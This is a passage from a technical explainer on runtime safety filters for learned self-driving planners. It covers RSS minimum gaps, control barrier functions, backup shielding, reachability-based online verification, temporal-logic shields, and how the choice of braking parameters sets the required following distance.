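- The limit on the front car's braking determines how far that car travels before it stops. A boulder falling into its path could stop it sooner.
- The response time and the acceleration limit determine where the ego vehicle is, and how fast it is going, when it starts to brake.
- The ego vehicle's braking rate determines where it stops. Overheated brakes or a patch of ice would lengthen that distance.
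- The car ahead must not roll backwards, as cars sometimes do on icy hills.
- The gap must be safe to begin with, and a car that cuts in can take that away.

Koopman and colleagues list all these hazards. The proof also depends on correct measurements of the gap and both speeds, so it does not protect against perception errors.

The proof doesn't depend on how the ego vehicle drives when the gap is safe. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose layering the same response over a human driver's control. This strongly supports the containment claim. As long as the assumptions hold, a style cost learned from tailgaters has the same guarantee as one learned from cautious drivers.

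### Sideways distance, right of way and hidden road users

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. To calculate the safe sideways distance, RSS assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake until neither is moving sideways, with a small margin left between them. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) uses a response time of 0.1 seconds, sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², sideways braking of 2 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres. With these values, two cars driving straight ahead need a sideways gap of 22 centimetres.

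The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car directly behind another is always too close sideways, so when the gap between them becomes too short, the car behind must brake. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. If a driver cuts in 40 metres ahead of an ego vehicle that needs a gap of 79 metres, the driver has therefore broken the rule, not the ego vehicle. The fifth rule still requires the ego vehicle to brake or steer clear if it can do so without causing another crash. Mobileye says the ego vehicle may cross a lane line to do this.

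At a junction, the two cars' paths cross, so RSS uses priority. If the car without priority can stop before it enters the other's path, the situation is safe and the car with priority may drive normally. The car with priority must still avoid a crash if it can. For example, if another car has entered on red and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light and room to stop must stop.

Where the view is blocked, the ego vehicle must allow for hidden road users, but only those moving at a reasonable speed. Without this limit, it could never pull out past a building, since a car might always be coming fast enough to hit it. The car ahead can also hide a stationary vehicle. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that gap too long for normal motorway driving, so they let the ego vehicle assume that the car ahead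 is keeping its own safe distance. With the numbers used earlier, however, their rule for visible cars requires an even longer gap of 79 metres.

The ego vehicle can check road users one at a time, even at a busy junction with dozens of them. Each check sets an upper limit on its acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies them all. If the car ahead requires braking at 4 m/s² and a car in the next lane permits acceleration of 2 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² complies with both.

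This works because the basic responses only require a car to hold back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a small change to the rules that would require a car to speed up slightly when another approaches quickly from behind. A car caught between a tailgater and a braking car would then have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve such conflicts, the planner would have to evaluate all the vehicles together, which takes much more computing and a different proof.

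### What the theorem promises

If every road user follows the rules and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions. On real roads some drivers won't follow the rules, so the guarantee is only that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash. But RSS defines a road user as responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response, so an ego vehicle that follows the rules can never be responsible by definition.

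An example in the 2017 paper shows how avoiding responsibility for a crash can differ from preventing harm. A pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing, and a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may pass at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop. A planner could learn from human drivers to pass waiting pedestrians without slowing down, and RSS would never intervene.

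In the other example, the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The ego vehicle has traffic beside it and can't swerve, so it hits the stationary vehicle. The ego vehicle had assumed, as the rules allow, that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly to blame.

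### Objections to sudden braking

The rule does not restrict the ego vehicle just outside the minimum gap, but soon after the vehicle crosses inside, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. A style cost learned from tailgaters makes this happen often because it keeps the ego vehicle at the limit. Suppose the ego vehicle is following at exactly 79 metres and the car ahead slows from 30 to 29 m/s. The minimum gap rises to almost 83 metres, so the situation is now dangerous and the ego vehicle must brake. If the style cost had kept it 100 metres back, it would not have to respond. Even if the rule prevents every crash, passengers and the drivers behind will notice the more frequent braking.

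In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that hard braking without warning can itself be dangerous. They therefore let engineers choose any braking profile (a planned fall in speed over time) and recalculate the minimum gap to match. The same kind of inductive proof then applies. They propose a profile that limits jerk, so the car starts to brake earlier and more gently.

Braking that starts more gently needs a larger gap. With the same speeds and braking rates, but no response delay, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² immediately needs 56 metres. If its braking builds up by 2 m/s² each second, it needs 86 metres. The extra 30 metres allows more comfortable braking, and the amount depends on the choice of jerk limit.

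The Fuzzy Safety Model, another rule for car-following, brakes gently as soon as either of two risk measures rises above zero. According to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), it copies defensive drivers, who slow comfortably early to avoid braking harshly later. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) contrasts it with an RSS model that decelerates as soon as both the lengthways and sideways margins are broken.

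*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the fuzzy model as its main reference for deciding which vehicle was responsible in a simulated conflict. It uses graduated braking rather than a switch between safe and unsafe because graduated braking is closer to how drivers brake. RSS is a secondary check that provides a formal safety limit.

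### Swerving, merging and changing conditions

The minimum gap allows only for braking, but a driver can sometimes steer around an obstacle. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so above a certain speed a swerve takes less road than a stop. De Iaco and colleagues added swerving to RSS and calculated that it allows a shorter gap above 8.1, 11.4 and 14.6 m/s for comfortable braking of 2, 3 and 4 m/s² respectively. The gap shrinks by up to 42%. They also prove that no collisions occur on a straight road if every vehicle keeps the new distance.

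Their proof requires a free lane or shoulder and assumes that no vehicle brakes and swerves at the same time. The safe gap also depends on the two vehicles ahead, because the nearer one may swerve and leave the ego vehicle behind another that is braking. The ego vehicle can therefore no longer check each road user separately.

RSS has a different weakness in motorway merges. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *eRSS-RAMP* that it defines which car counts as being in front when two routes meet, but doesn't spell out how the cars should respond. They add conditions for pulling in ahead of or behind a car on the main road. If there is never enough room, the ego vehicle must stop before its lane ends. In simulation, their planner reduced the length of a merge by 53.0% and its duration by 73.5%. But they also changed the path planner, so these figures don't show how much the new rules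 contributed.

Lin and colleagues also review proposals to shorten or lengthen the minimum gap. One replaces the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's most recent acceleration and adds a fixed gap for when the cars are at rest. In the earlier example, an ego vehicle at constant speed would need about 8 metres less before the fixed gap is added. Another lengthens the minimum gap to allow for human drivers' mistakes.

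Hasuo raises the broader difficulty that each type of traffic scene needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of scenes. He answers that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection of rules can only grow. An incomplete collection can still protect the ego vehicle in the scenes it covers, for instance by triggering a switch to a simpler backup controller. Researchers are still extending RSS, most recently in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

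Weather and road surface can affect two cars in the same scene differently. According to Koopman and colleagues, a rule that always assumes the worst case, with the ego vehicle on ice and the car ahead on a surface with good grip, could require a gap of more than half a kilometre. They suggest dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own limits and proof. One region might cover speeds of 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway. The ego vehicle would estimate the current conditions and apply the limits for the matching region.

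The proof for a region holds only if the ego vehicle has picked the right region. Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", which is close to the relocation claim, but they reply that the uncertainty is easier to manage in this form. For example, the car can switch to cautious limits when the temperature is near freezing, before it has detected any ice. But if it applies the dry-road limits on an icy bridge, it can keep the gap that the rule requires and still be unable to stop in time.

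## Writing the rule as a filter or a shield

The minimum gap in RSS and its proper response are one example of a safety filter, a run-time component that passes safe commands unchanged and corrects unsafe ones. The filter's designers choose a set of safe states, where a state lists the relevant positions and speeds. A monitor checks whether the learned planner's command would keep the vehicle in that set. If not, the filter changes the command, ideally as little as possible.

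A state can be free of collisions and still be unsafe. An ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, needs 25 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². The safe set must therefore contain only states from which the ego vehicle can stay in the set indefinitely. Finding such a set is the hard part, and filters differ mainly in how they do it.

### Control barrier functions

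A control barrier function describes the safe set with a single number, h, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

Here κ is a positive constant that sets how fast h may fall. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly, but the limit tightens as h shrinks, and on the edge h may not fall at all. With κ at 0.5 per second, h loses at most 39% of its value each second, so it can approach zero but never cross it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses this linear form for cruise control on roads of unknown slope. Other versions replace κh with a different increasing function of h.

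Suppose the rule requires a headway of 1.5 seconds, so h is the gap minus 1.5 times the ego vehicle's speed. The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 32 metres behind a car that holds a steady 18 m/s. Then h is 32 − 30, or 2 metres. The gap is closing at 2 m/s, and each 1 m/s² of acceleration makes h fall by a further 1.5 m/s. With a rate of 0.5, h may fall by at most 1 m/s, so the acceleration a must satisfy:

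−2 − 1.5a ≥ −0.5 × 2

This limits the acceleration a to at most about −0.67 m/s². If the learned planner commands +0.5 m/s², the filter replaces it with −0.67 m/s², the nearest permitted value. The filter leaves a command of −1 m/s² unchanged. When there are several limits and both steering and acceleration to set, the filter finds the nearest permitted command by solving a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that takes a computer milliseconds.

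If the learned planner keeps commanding more speed, the filter keeps correcting it, and the ego vehicle settles at 18 m/s with a gap of 27 metres. Without the filter, a planner that had learned to follow at 0.8 seconds would have closed the gap to about 14 metres. The filter prevents this without using any information about how the planner works.

A lower rate makes the correction start earlier. At 0.2 per second, the ego vehicle in the example would have to brake at 1.07 m/s² or harder. At 2 per second, it could accelerate at up to 1.33 m/s², and the learned command would pass. All three filters protect the same headway.

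Much of this method comes from work on cruise control. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) used a headway of 1.8 seconds, which follows from the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes a filter with the same headway on a full-size lorry without a trailer. In the test scenario, the lorry's ordinary cruise controller led to a collision without the filter but not with it.

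The simple headway barrier does not depend on how hard the ego vehicle can brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of exactly 30 metres, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. The ego vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². If it braked that hard immediately, it would stop 5 metres behind the other car. But the barrier condition requires only enough braking to stop h from falling, and this starts at zero and reaches 4 m/s² after about a second. From then on, no available command satisfies the condition, and the ego vehicle hits the stationary car at nearly 6 m/s even with its brakes at their limit.

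Ames and colleagues dealt with this by building the braking limit into h, so that the safe set contains only states from which the permitted braking is enough to maintain the headway. In their simulation, a car approached a slower one with braking limited to a quarter of gravity. With the new barrier, it started braking earlier and maintained the headway without exceeding the limit. They derived the formula by hand for this problem and left the general case open. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) write in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the general case is still open, and that engineers often use barrier functions without knowing whether a permitted command will always exist.

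### Keeping a way out

Backup-based filters use a known safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, instead of a formula. They accept a command only if that manoeuvre will still work afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions.

Model predictive shielding is the simplest approach. At each update, the filter simulates the planner's command for one short interval, followed by a backup manoeuvre. If the whole simulated trajectory is safe and ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe, the filter accepts the command. Otherwise, it starts the backup manoeuvre. If the model is right, the manoeuvre is certain to work, because the filter already checked it from this state at the previous update.

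Model predictive shielding can be applied to the 32-metre example with braking at 4 m/s² as the backup manoeuvre, a car ahead that could brake at 8 m/s², and a check every 0.05 seconds. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for one interval and then brakes, it stops with 1.1 metres to spare. The shield accepts this command, which the barrier function overrode, because it only has to prevent a collision, not maintain a 1.5-second headway. After 0.25 seconds of acceleration, the spare distance is gone and the shield brakes at 4 m/s². One interval of braking frees enough room for the shield to accept the learned command again, so the ego vehicle would alternate between gentle acceleration and firm braking.

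A fixed switching time can also cause needless interventions. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, a car drove in a clear motorway lane. Its backup manoeuvre was to cross the next lane, which held a moving vehicle, into an empty lane beyond. Staying in lane was safe, but an immediate backup manoeuvre would have crossed the other vehicle's path. Model predictive shielding left the main controller in charge only 67.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a barrier function built from the same backup manoeuvre.

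gatekeeper, the third method in the comparison, tries many switching times. It accepts the main controller's plan if there is any later moment, up to 6 seconds ahead in this test, at which the backup manoeuvre would work. It left the controller in charge 100% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every command that model predictive shielding accepts, provided both use the same model and backup manoeuvre. The price is a longer forecast. A plan that becomes recoverable only after four seconds depends on where the software expects other vehicles to be in four seconds.

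Xu and colleagues tested filters on ten learned policies taken from early in training, when they still crashed often. In simulations of a roundabout and a junction, the vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre without a filter. Five barrier filters that looked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. Every remaining collision followed a moment when no available command satisfied the barrier condition, as in the braking example above. The six filters that looked ahead along a braking manoeuvre prevented all collisions, although two of them sometimes let the vehicle reach states that their guarantee didn't cover.

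Model predictive shielding prevented every crash, but it switched a vehicle to full braking 65.7 times per 1,000 0.1-second steps, compared with 3.3 times for Xu and colleagues' own filter. Their filter computes the smallest clearance during a full stop and uses it as the barrier function, so it can make small corrections before a full stop becomes necessary. Its guarantee assumes that all the vehicles share their positions and routes and run the same filter, conditions far from those of ordinary traffic.

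The end of the backup manoeuvre also needs a definition. Xu and colleagues count any vehicle as safe once it has stopped clear of other vehicles and the lane boundaries. A car that stops in its lane on a motorway may meet this definition and still be in danger from the traffic behind.

### Covering every lawful future

A backup check is only as reliable as its forecast of other road users. Online verification covers every movement they could lawfully make instead of a single forecast, and repeats the check for each new plan as the vehicle drives. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

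Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach from its present one. For another car, the result is an occupancy set, which is all the ground the car could occupy at a given moment. In the examples in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that cars can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². A car travelling at 18 m/s could then be anywhere from 14 to 22 metres further on after one second, and from 20 to 52 metres after two. Within a few seconds, the sets of several cars can block the whole road.

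Assuming that other drivers obey traffic law shrinks the sets of positions their cars could reach. Pek and colleagues assume that other drivers don't reverse, don't accelerate beyond a chosen speed, and don't move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these assumptions, the software drops that assumption for that driver. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the rule throughout the computation instead of only removing illegal positions from the final set, because a car could reach some of the remaining positions only through an illegal manoeuvre. In its example with a no-passing sign, this gives a smaller set that still includes every lawful movement, so the ego vehicle has more room to plan.

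Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, turn these sets into a filter as follows:

1. A planner of any kind proposes an intended motion, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The software computes the occupancy sets and finds the last moment at which the ego vehicle could abandon the motion and still avoid all of them.
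3. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a lasting safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
4. The ego vehicle follows the intended motion while the software repeats these steps. If it can't verify a new plan in time, the ego vehicle follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has.

The stored trajectory stays valid when other road users behave unexpectedly, because the check already allowed for everything they could lawfully do. The framework of Pek and colleagues keeps it in a separate memory, so the vehicle can use it even if the planning computer fails. Pek and Althoff tried their method on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands, a harder test than a planner that had learned to tailgate. They concluded that the method could greatly reduce accidents without making the vehicle overly cautious.

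*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls its guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. The guarantee also depends on the physical limits in the model. In their examples, Pek and colleagues limit pedestrians to an acceleration of 0.6 m/s², so in the model someone who steps off the kerb moves at most 1.2 metres in two seconds. A person who reaches a walking pace of 1.4 m/s in half a second would cover about 2.5 metres in the same two seconds. The ego vehicle could pass every check and still hit that person. The mistake is in a number in the rule layer, which supports the relocation claim.

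### From a traffic rule to a list of actions

Some traffic rules concern the order of events. At a stop sign, a driver must not enter the junction before stopping. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before, after or until something else. The stop-sign rule becomes "not enter W stopped", where W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. A shield is a safety filter that software derives from a formal specification such as this one.

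The derivation has four steps:

1. Software converts the formula into a small state machine that remembers what the rule depends on. Here it only has to remember whether the ego vehicle has stopped.
2. It combines this memory with a simplified model of the vehicle and the road, which has a finite number of states.
3. It marks every state that breaks the rule. Then it marks every state in which all actions lead to marked states, and repeats this until it finds no more.
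4. For each unmarked state, it lists the actions that lead only to unmarked states.

Suppose the model allows speeds of 0, 2, 4 and 6 m/s. Each second, the ego vehicle can speed up by 2 m/s, hold its speed or slow down by 2 m/s, and it then travels for one second at the new speed. The list for an approach to the stop line includes these entries:

| Distance to the line | Speed | Has it stopped? | Speed up | Hold | Slow down |
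|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m/s | No | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 m | 4 m/s | No | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 0 m | 2 m/s | No | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Not possible |

Speeding up in the first row would not break the rule immediately, but the ego vehicle would reach the line at 6 m/s, too fast to stop before entering. Step 3 detects in advance when an action would make a violation unavoidable. In the third row, a planner that had learned rolling stops from human drivers would otherwise keep moving, but the shield allows it only to stop.

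However, the formula doesn't specify where the ego vehicle must stop, so a standstill in a queue 30 metres back would satisfy it. The shield would then let the vehicle roll through the junction without stopping at the line. This error would come from the rule, since the shield would have enforced it correctly. A better rule would require a stop close to the line.

When other road users can also move, the shield allows an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever they do. This makes the list grow very quickly. Pek and colleagues estimate that a road with five lanes and ten other road users has about 10⁸² situations, with only 20 possible values for each quantity. No computer could store such a list, so shields use a coarse model or cover only a few rules at a time.

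Another option is to check actions against the rules during the drive. *SanDRA* (2025) does this for a planner in which a large language model proposes actions. For each proposal, the software computes the states that the ego vehicle could reach while carrying out the action and obeying the formal traffic rules. If no such states exist, the vehicle cannot lawfully carry out the action.

### The simplex architecture

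Several of these filters are versions of an older design called the simplex architecture, which has two controllers. The advanced controller can be anything, including a learned planner that nobody fully understands. The baseline controller is simple and built for safety. A decision module uses the advanced controller as much as possible and switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical.

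Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, show that RSS fits this design. The minimum gap is the switching condition, and the proper response is the baseline controller. Once the gap is comfortably safe again, the decision module switches back to the advanced controller. Their proof, like the RSS proof, holds for any advanced controller.

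They also stack one simplex design on another, so that the vehicle loses some abilities before it loses its safety guarantee. In their example, a car has to stop at a chosen place on the shoulder. The upper layer guarantees that it will get there safely as long as the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, the lower layer takes over with the ordinary RSS rule, which still guarantees that the car won't collide, but not that it will reach the shoulder.

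Model predictive shielding is a simplex design whose decision module looks ahead. Online verification also plans a new baseline trajectory in every cycle. A barrier function adjusts the learned command by the amount needed instead of switching controllers. This usually makes driving smoother but requires a valid formula for h.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
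| Control barrier function | A formula for h that respects the braking limit | The vehicle stays in the safe set | It can get the vehicle stuck |
| Model predictive shielding | A backup manoeuvre and a model to simulate it | A working backup manoeuvre always remains | Abrupt and sometimes needless interventions |
| gatekeeper | The same, with a longer forecast | The same | More reliance on the forecast |
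| Online verification | Limits on how others can move, and a fail-safe planner | No collision if others stay within those limits | Large occupancy sets can rule out good plans |
| Shield from temporal logic | A formal rule and a finite model | The rule holds in the model | The list of states grows very quickly |

All five guarantees assume that the sensors and the vehicle model are accurate. Computing time rarely limits the filters in the first three rows. In the motorway test by Kim and colleagues, model predictive shielding took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, gatekeeper took 3.6, and the barrier function built from a backup manoeuvre took 27.9.

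### Side effects on the closed loop

A filter changes the vehicle's motion, and the planner then reacts to the changed situation. Together they form a closed loop, which can behave in ways that neither part would alone. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that a controller that always reaches its target on its own may fail to do so when a barrier filter is added. The system may instead come to rest in the wrong place or fall into a limit cycle, a repeating motion that never settles.

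Most of the theory behind this comes from Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They prove that the unwanted resting points can lie only on the edge of the safe set, where the controller pushes straight outwards and the filter exactly cancels the push. For example, if a small robot's target is directly behind a round pillar, the controller drives the robot towards the pillar and the filter stops it at the edge. The robot stays there because neither pushes it sideways.

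Changing h or the rate doesn't remove such a point if the safe set stays the same. For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that avoiding a single bounded obstacle always creates at least one resting point. The best outcome is one unstable point, which the robot leaves after the slightest disturbance. A stable point is worse, because the robot moves toward it from nearby positions and stays there. However, a suitable choice of the filter's parameters rules out limit cycles in these systems.

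Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by tuning the controller and the filter together. In a test with several obstacles, the original design had three stable resting points. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and every simulated trajectory reached the target. The simulations modeled points moving in a plane, not cars, and the proofs concern controllers much simpler than a learned planner.

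Cars can have resting points of the same kind. In the 32-metre example, the ego vehicle settles on the edge of the safe set, 27 metres behind the car ahead, because the filter cancels the planner's push for a shorter gap. The rule's designers want this result here. Stopping at a resting point would be a fault if the car ahead were a parked van and the planner kept pushing forwards when it should steer around. Even with the filter working as designed, the ego vehicle would stand behind the van indefinitely.

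Filtered driving can also be uncomfortable and inconsiderate. Xu and colleagues compared their filtered policies with 1,264 human-driven vehicles recorded at a German roundabout. The filtered vehicles had no collisions and a median travel time of 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 seconds for the human-driven vehicles. But their typical jerk was about four times as high, since neither the reward nor the filter penalised it.

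The filtered policies also entered ahead of circulating vehicles at shorter gaps than human drivers did. Human drivers were equally likely to enter or wait when the circulating vehicle was 3.9 seconds away, while for the filtered policies this gap was 1.4 seconds. The filter has no rule about priority, so it permits any entry it can certify as collision-free. In one case, a circulating vehicle with the right of way had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let the entering vehicle in.

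## Setting the numbers in the rule

Engineers writing a priority rule for the roundabout would have to decide how hard an entering vehicle may make the others brake, and they cannot derive that figure from a proof. RSS and the other filters depend on similar figures. The RSS proof holds for any braking limits that meet its conditions, including limits that real cars exceed.

### What each number does to the gap

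In the earlier motorway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the minimum gap is 79 metres. Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| Car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 90 m | 3.0 s |
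| Response time of 0.3 s instead of 0.5 | 70 m | 2.3 s |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 | 103 m | 3.4 s |

The ego vehicle's braking rate has the largest effect on the gap. Raising it from 4 to 5 m/s² shortens the gap by 24 metres, while raising the assumed braking rate of the car ahead from 8 to 9 m/s² lengthens it by only 6 metres. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so a change of 1 m/s² has more effect on the lower rate, which is the ego vehicle's.

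The tailgater and the cautious driver whose recordings trained the two style costs preferred gaps of 24 and 70 metres, a difference of 46 metres. Raising the ego vehicle's braking figure from 4 to 6 m/s² changes the gap the rule requires by 40 metres. An engineer could defend 4 m/s² as an allowance for worn tyres or a damp road, or 6 m/s² as what a sound car can do on a dry road. The choice of braking figure can therefore matter almost as much as the choice of demonstrations, as expected under the relocation claim.

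The minimum gap also affects how much traffic a road can carry. If every car were 5 metres long, drove at 30 m/s and kept the minimum gap, a lane would carry about 1,280 cars an hour under the 79-metre rule and 2,450 under the 39-metre one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who invented RSS, write in their 2017 paper that its parameters control a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A sound rule rests on assumptions that other drivers rarely break, and a useful one leaves room for normal driving. They want regulators to set the values because each one is an assumption that a driver is allowed to make about other people.

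They would also allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and a shorter response time and harder braking for robotic cars. A response time of 1 second and braking of 4 m/s² give the 103-metre gap in the table. If a regulator accepted 0.3 seconds and 6 m/s² for a robotic car, the gap would be 31 metres.

Published parameter sets differ less than that. Hasuo quotes one with a response time of 0.3 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which searches recorded traffic for dangerous situations, uses another. Koopman and colleagues work through many combinations, including one for a car ahead that brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s², the acceleration of free fall) and an ego vehicle that manages at least 0.6 g. With both cars at 30 m/s, the formula gives:

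| Parameter set | Response time | Ego acceleration | Ego braking | Braking of car ahead | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted by Hasuo | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 70 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 53 m |
| Koopman and colleagues, one combination | 0.5 s | 2.9 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 54 m |

All three sets would stop a planner from following at 24 metres, which supports containment. But a driver who leaves 60 metres, a headway of two seconds, breaks the rule under the first set and leaves more than the required distance under the other two.

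### The numbers in DriveIRL's filter

Phan-Minh and colleagues use different numbers in DriveIRL's safety filter. They assume that the ego vehicle follows a candidate trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³. They assume that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The filter rejects the candidate if the distance to the road user ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres.

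The speed limit on the Las Vegas Strip was 15 m/s. Suppose both cars are travelling at that speed and the candidate holds it. The ego vehicle covers 15 metres in the first second, 10.5 metres while its braking builds up, and another 39.8 metres before it stops, for a total of 65.3 metres. The car ahead stops in 32.1 metres. With the 1.5-metre margin, the filter requires a gap of about 35 metres, or a headway of 2.3 seconds.

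A driver in an emergency can brake much harder than 3.5 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14.1 metres, and the filter would have to require a gap of about 53 metres. An ego vehicle that started 35 metres back and braked at its planned 2.5 m/s² would hit the other car at about 9 m/s.

But the ego vehicle can also brake harder, since DriveIRL's candidates include braking at 5 m/s². If it brakes at that rate after the first second, with the same limit on jerk, it stops in 47.8 metres instead of 65.3 and needs a gap of about 35 metres behind a car braking at 8 m/s². This is almost exactly the gap the filter already requires, because the low braking figure for the ego vehicle offsets the low figure for the car ahead.

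The safety of each figure depends on the other, although neither looks dangerous alone. An engineer who wanted the car to drive less timidly might raise the ego vehicle's braking figure to 5 m/s² and leave the other at 3.5 m/s². That would cut the required gap to about 17 metres and leave no reserve for an emergency stop. The paper calls 3.5 m/s² a "hard brake" for other vehicles and 5 m/s² a hard brake for the ego vehicle.

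Some of the filter's numbers seem to be set for comfort. Phan-Minh and colleagues say the filter gives its guarantee without compromising comfort. The limit on jerk alone adds about 5 metres to the gap. Comfort makes the rule stricter in this case, because a car that plans to brake gently must start braking from further back.

The filter is also stricter than the skilled drivers who supplied the demonstrations. When a candidate follows a car at the same constant speed, the filter requires a headway of about 1.9 seconds at 5 m/s and 2.3 seconds at 15 m/s. The drivers' headway fell below 1.7 seconds in 6.2% of the scenes, and the filter would have rejected their driving in any of those scenes where the two cars' speeds matched.

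### What physical limits can settle

One way to choose the numbers is to base them on the physical limits of cars. A cautious designer would assume that the car ahead can brake as hard as any car can, and that the ego vehicle will get only the weakest braking its brakes and the road might provide.

Koopman and colleagues show why neither limit is easy to find. Most vehicles cannot brake at more than 1 g, but some on public roads probably can. Owners fit better brakes and stickier tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg also affects braking. The ego vehicle's own braking varies with tyre wear and with water on the brakes. Cornering uses some of the tyres' grip, so a car in a tight bend has less left for braking.

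The minimum gap also depends on slope. On a 5% downhill grade, gravity reduces both cars' braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². In the motorway example, this raises the minimum gap from 79 to about 92 metres with the same speeds and brakes.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for 42 combinations of braking ability, with both cars at 25 m/s. These are some of their results:

| Braking of car ahead | Ego braking 0.05–0.1 g | 0.1–0.3 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.4–0.5 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
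|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674 m | 317 m | 79 m | 49 m | 19 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 338 m | 100 m | 70 m | 41 m |
| 1 g or more | 727 m | 370 m | 132 m | 102 m | 72 m |

Each entry allows for the worst case in its band. The last row has no upper limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, so its values are the same as for a car that stops instantly.

The values in the full set range from 1.4 to 727 metres, and a single rule for every case would have to use the highest. Koopman and colleagues reject such a rule as impractical. They also reject the easy compromise of picking a "worst case" that is only usually the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem". Using probability distributions in the formula would hide less of the uncertainty, but they think it would lose much of the benefit of having a proof.

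Their answer is to use the small regions of driving conditions described earlier, with some tests for where to draw the boundaries. A separate region is worth having only if it allows a much shorter gap in a common situation and the car can tell that it is in that region. The car might have to try its brakes from time to time to find out how well it can brake. Engineers can also check the calculation by testing the worst case in each region with a real vehicle on a test track.

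The car would choose its region partly based on prior knowledge, such as how likely a child is to follow a ball into the street. A developer could start with a car that stays below 20 km/h in most conditions and add faster regions after finishing the engineering for each one.

This is a good reply to the objection that RSS must be either unsafe or unusable, but it requires setting many more numbers. The 42 combinations cover one pair of speeds. Dividing each car's speed into ten bands would give 4,200 combinations, and someone must choose the limits of each.

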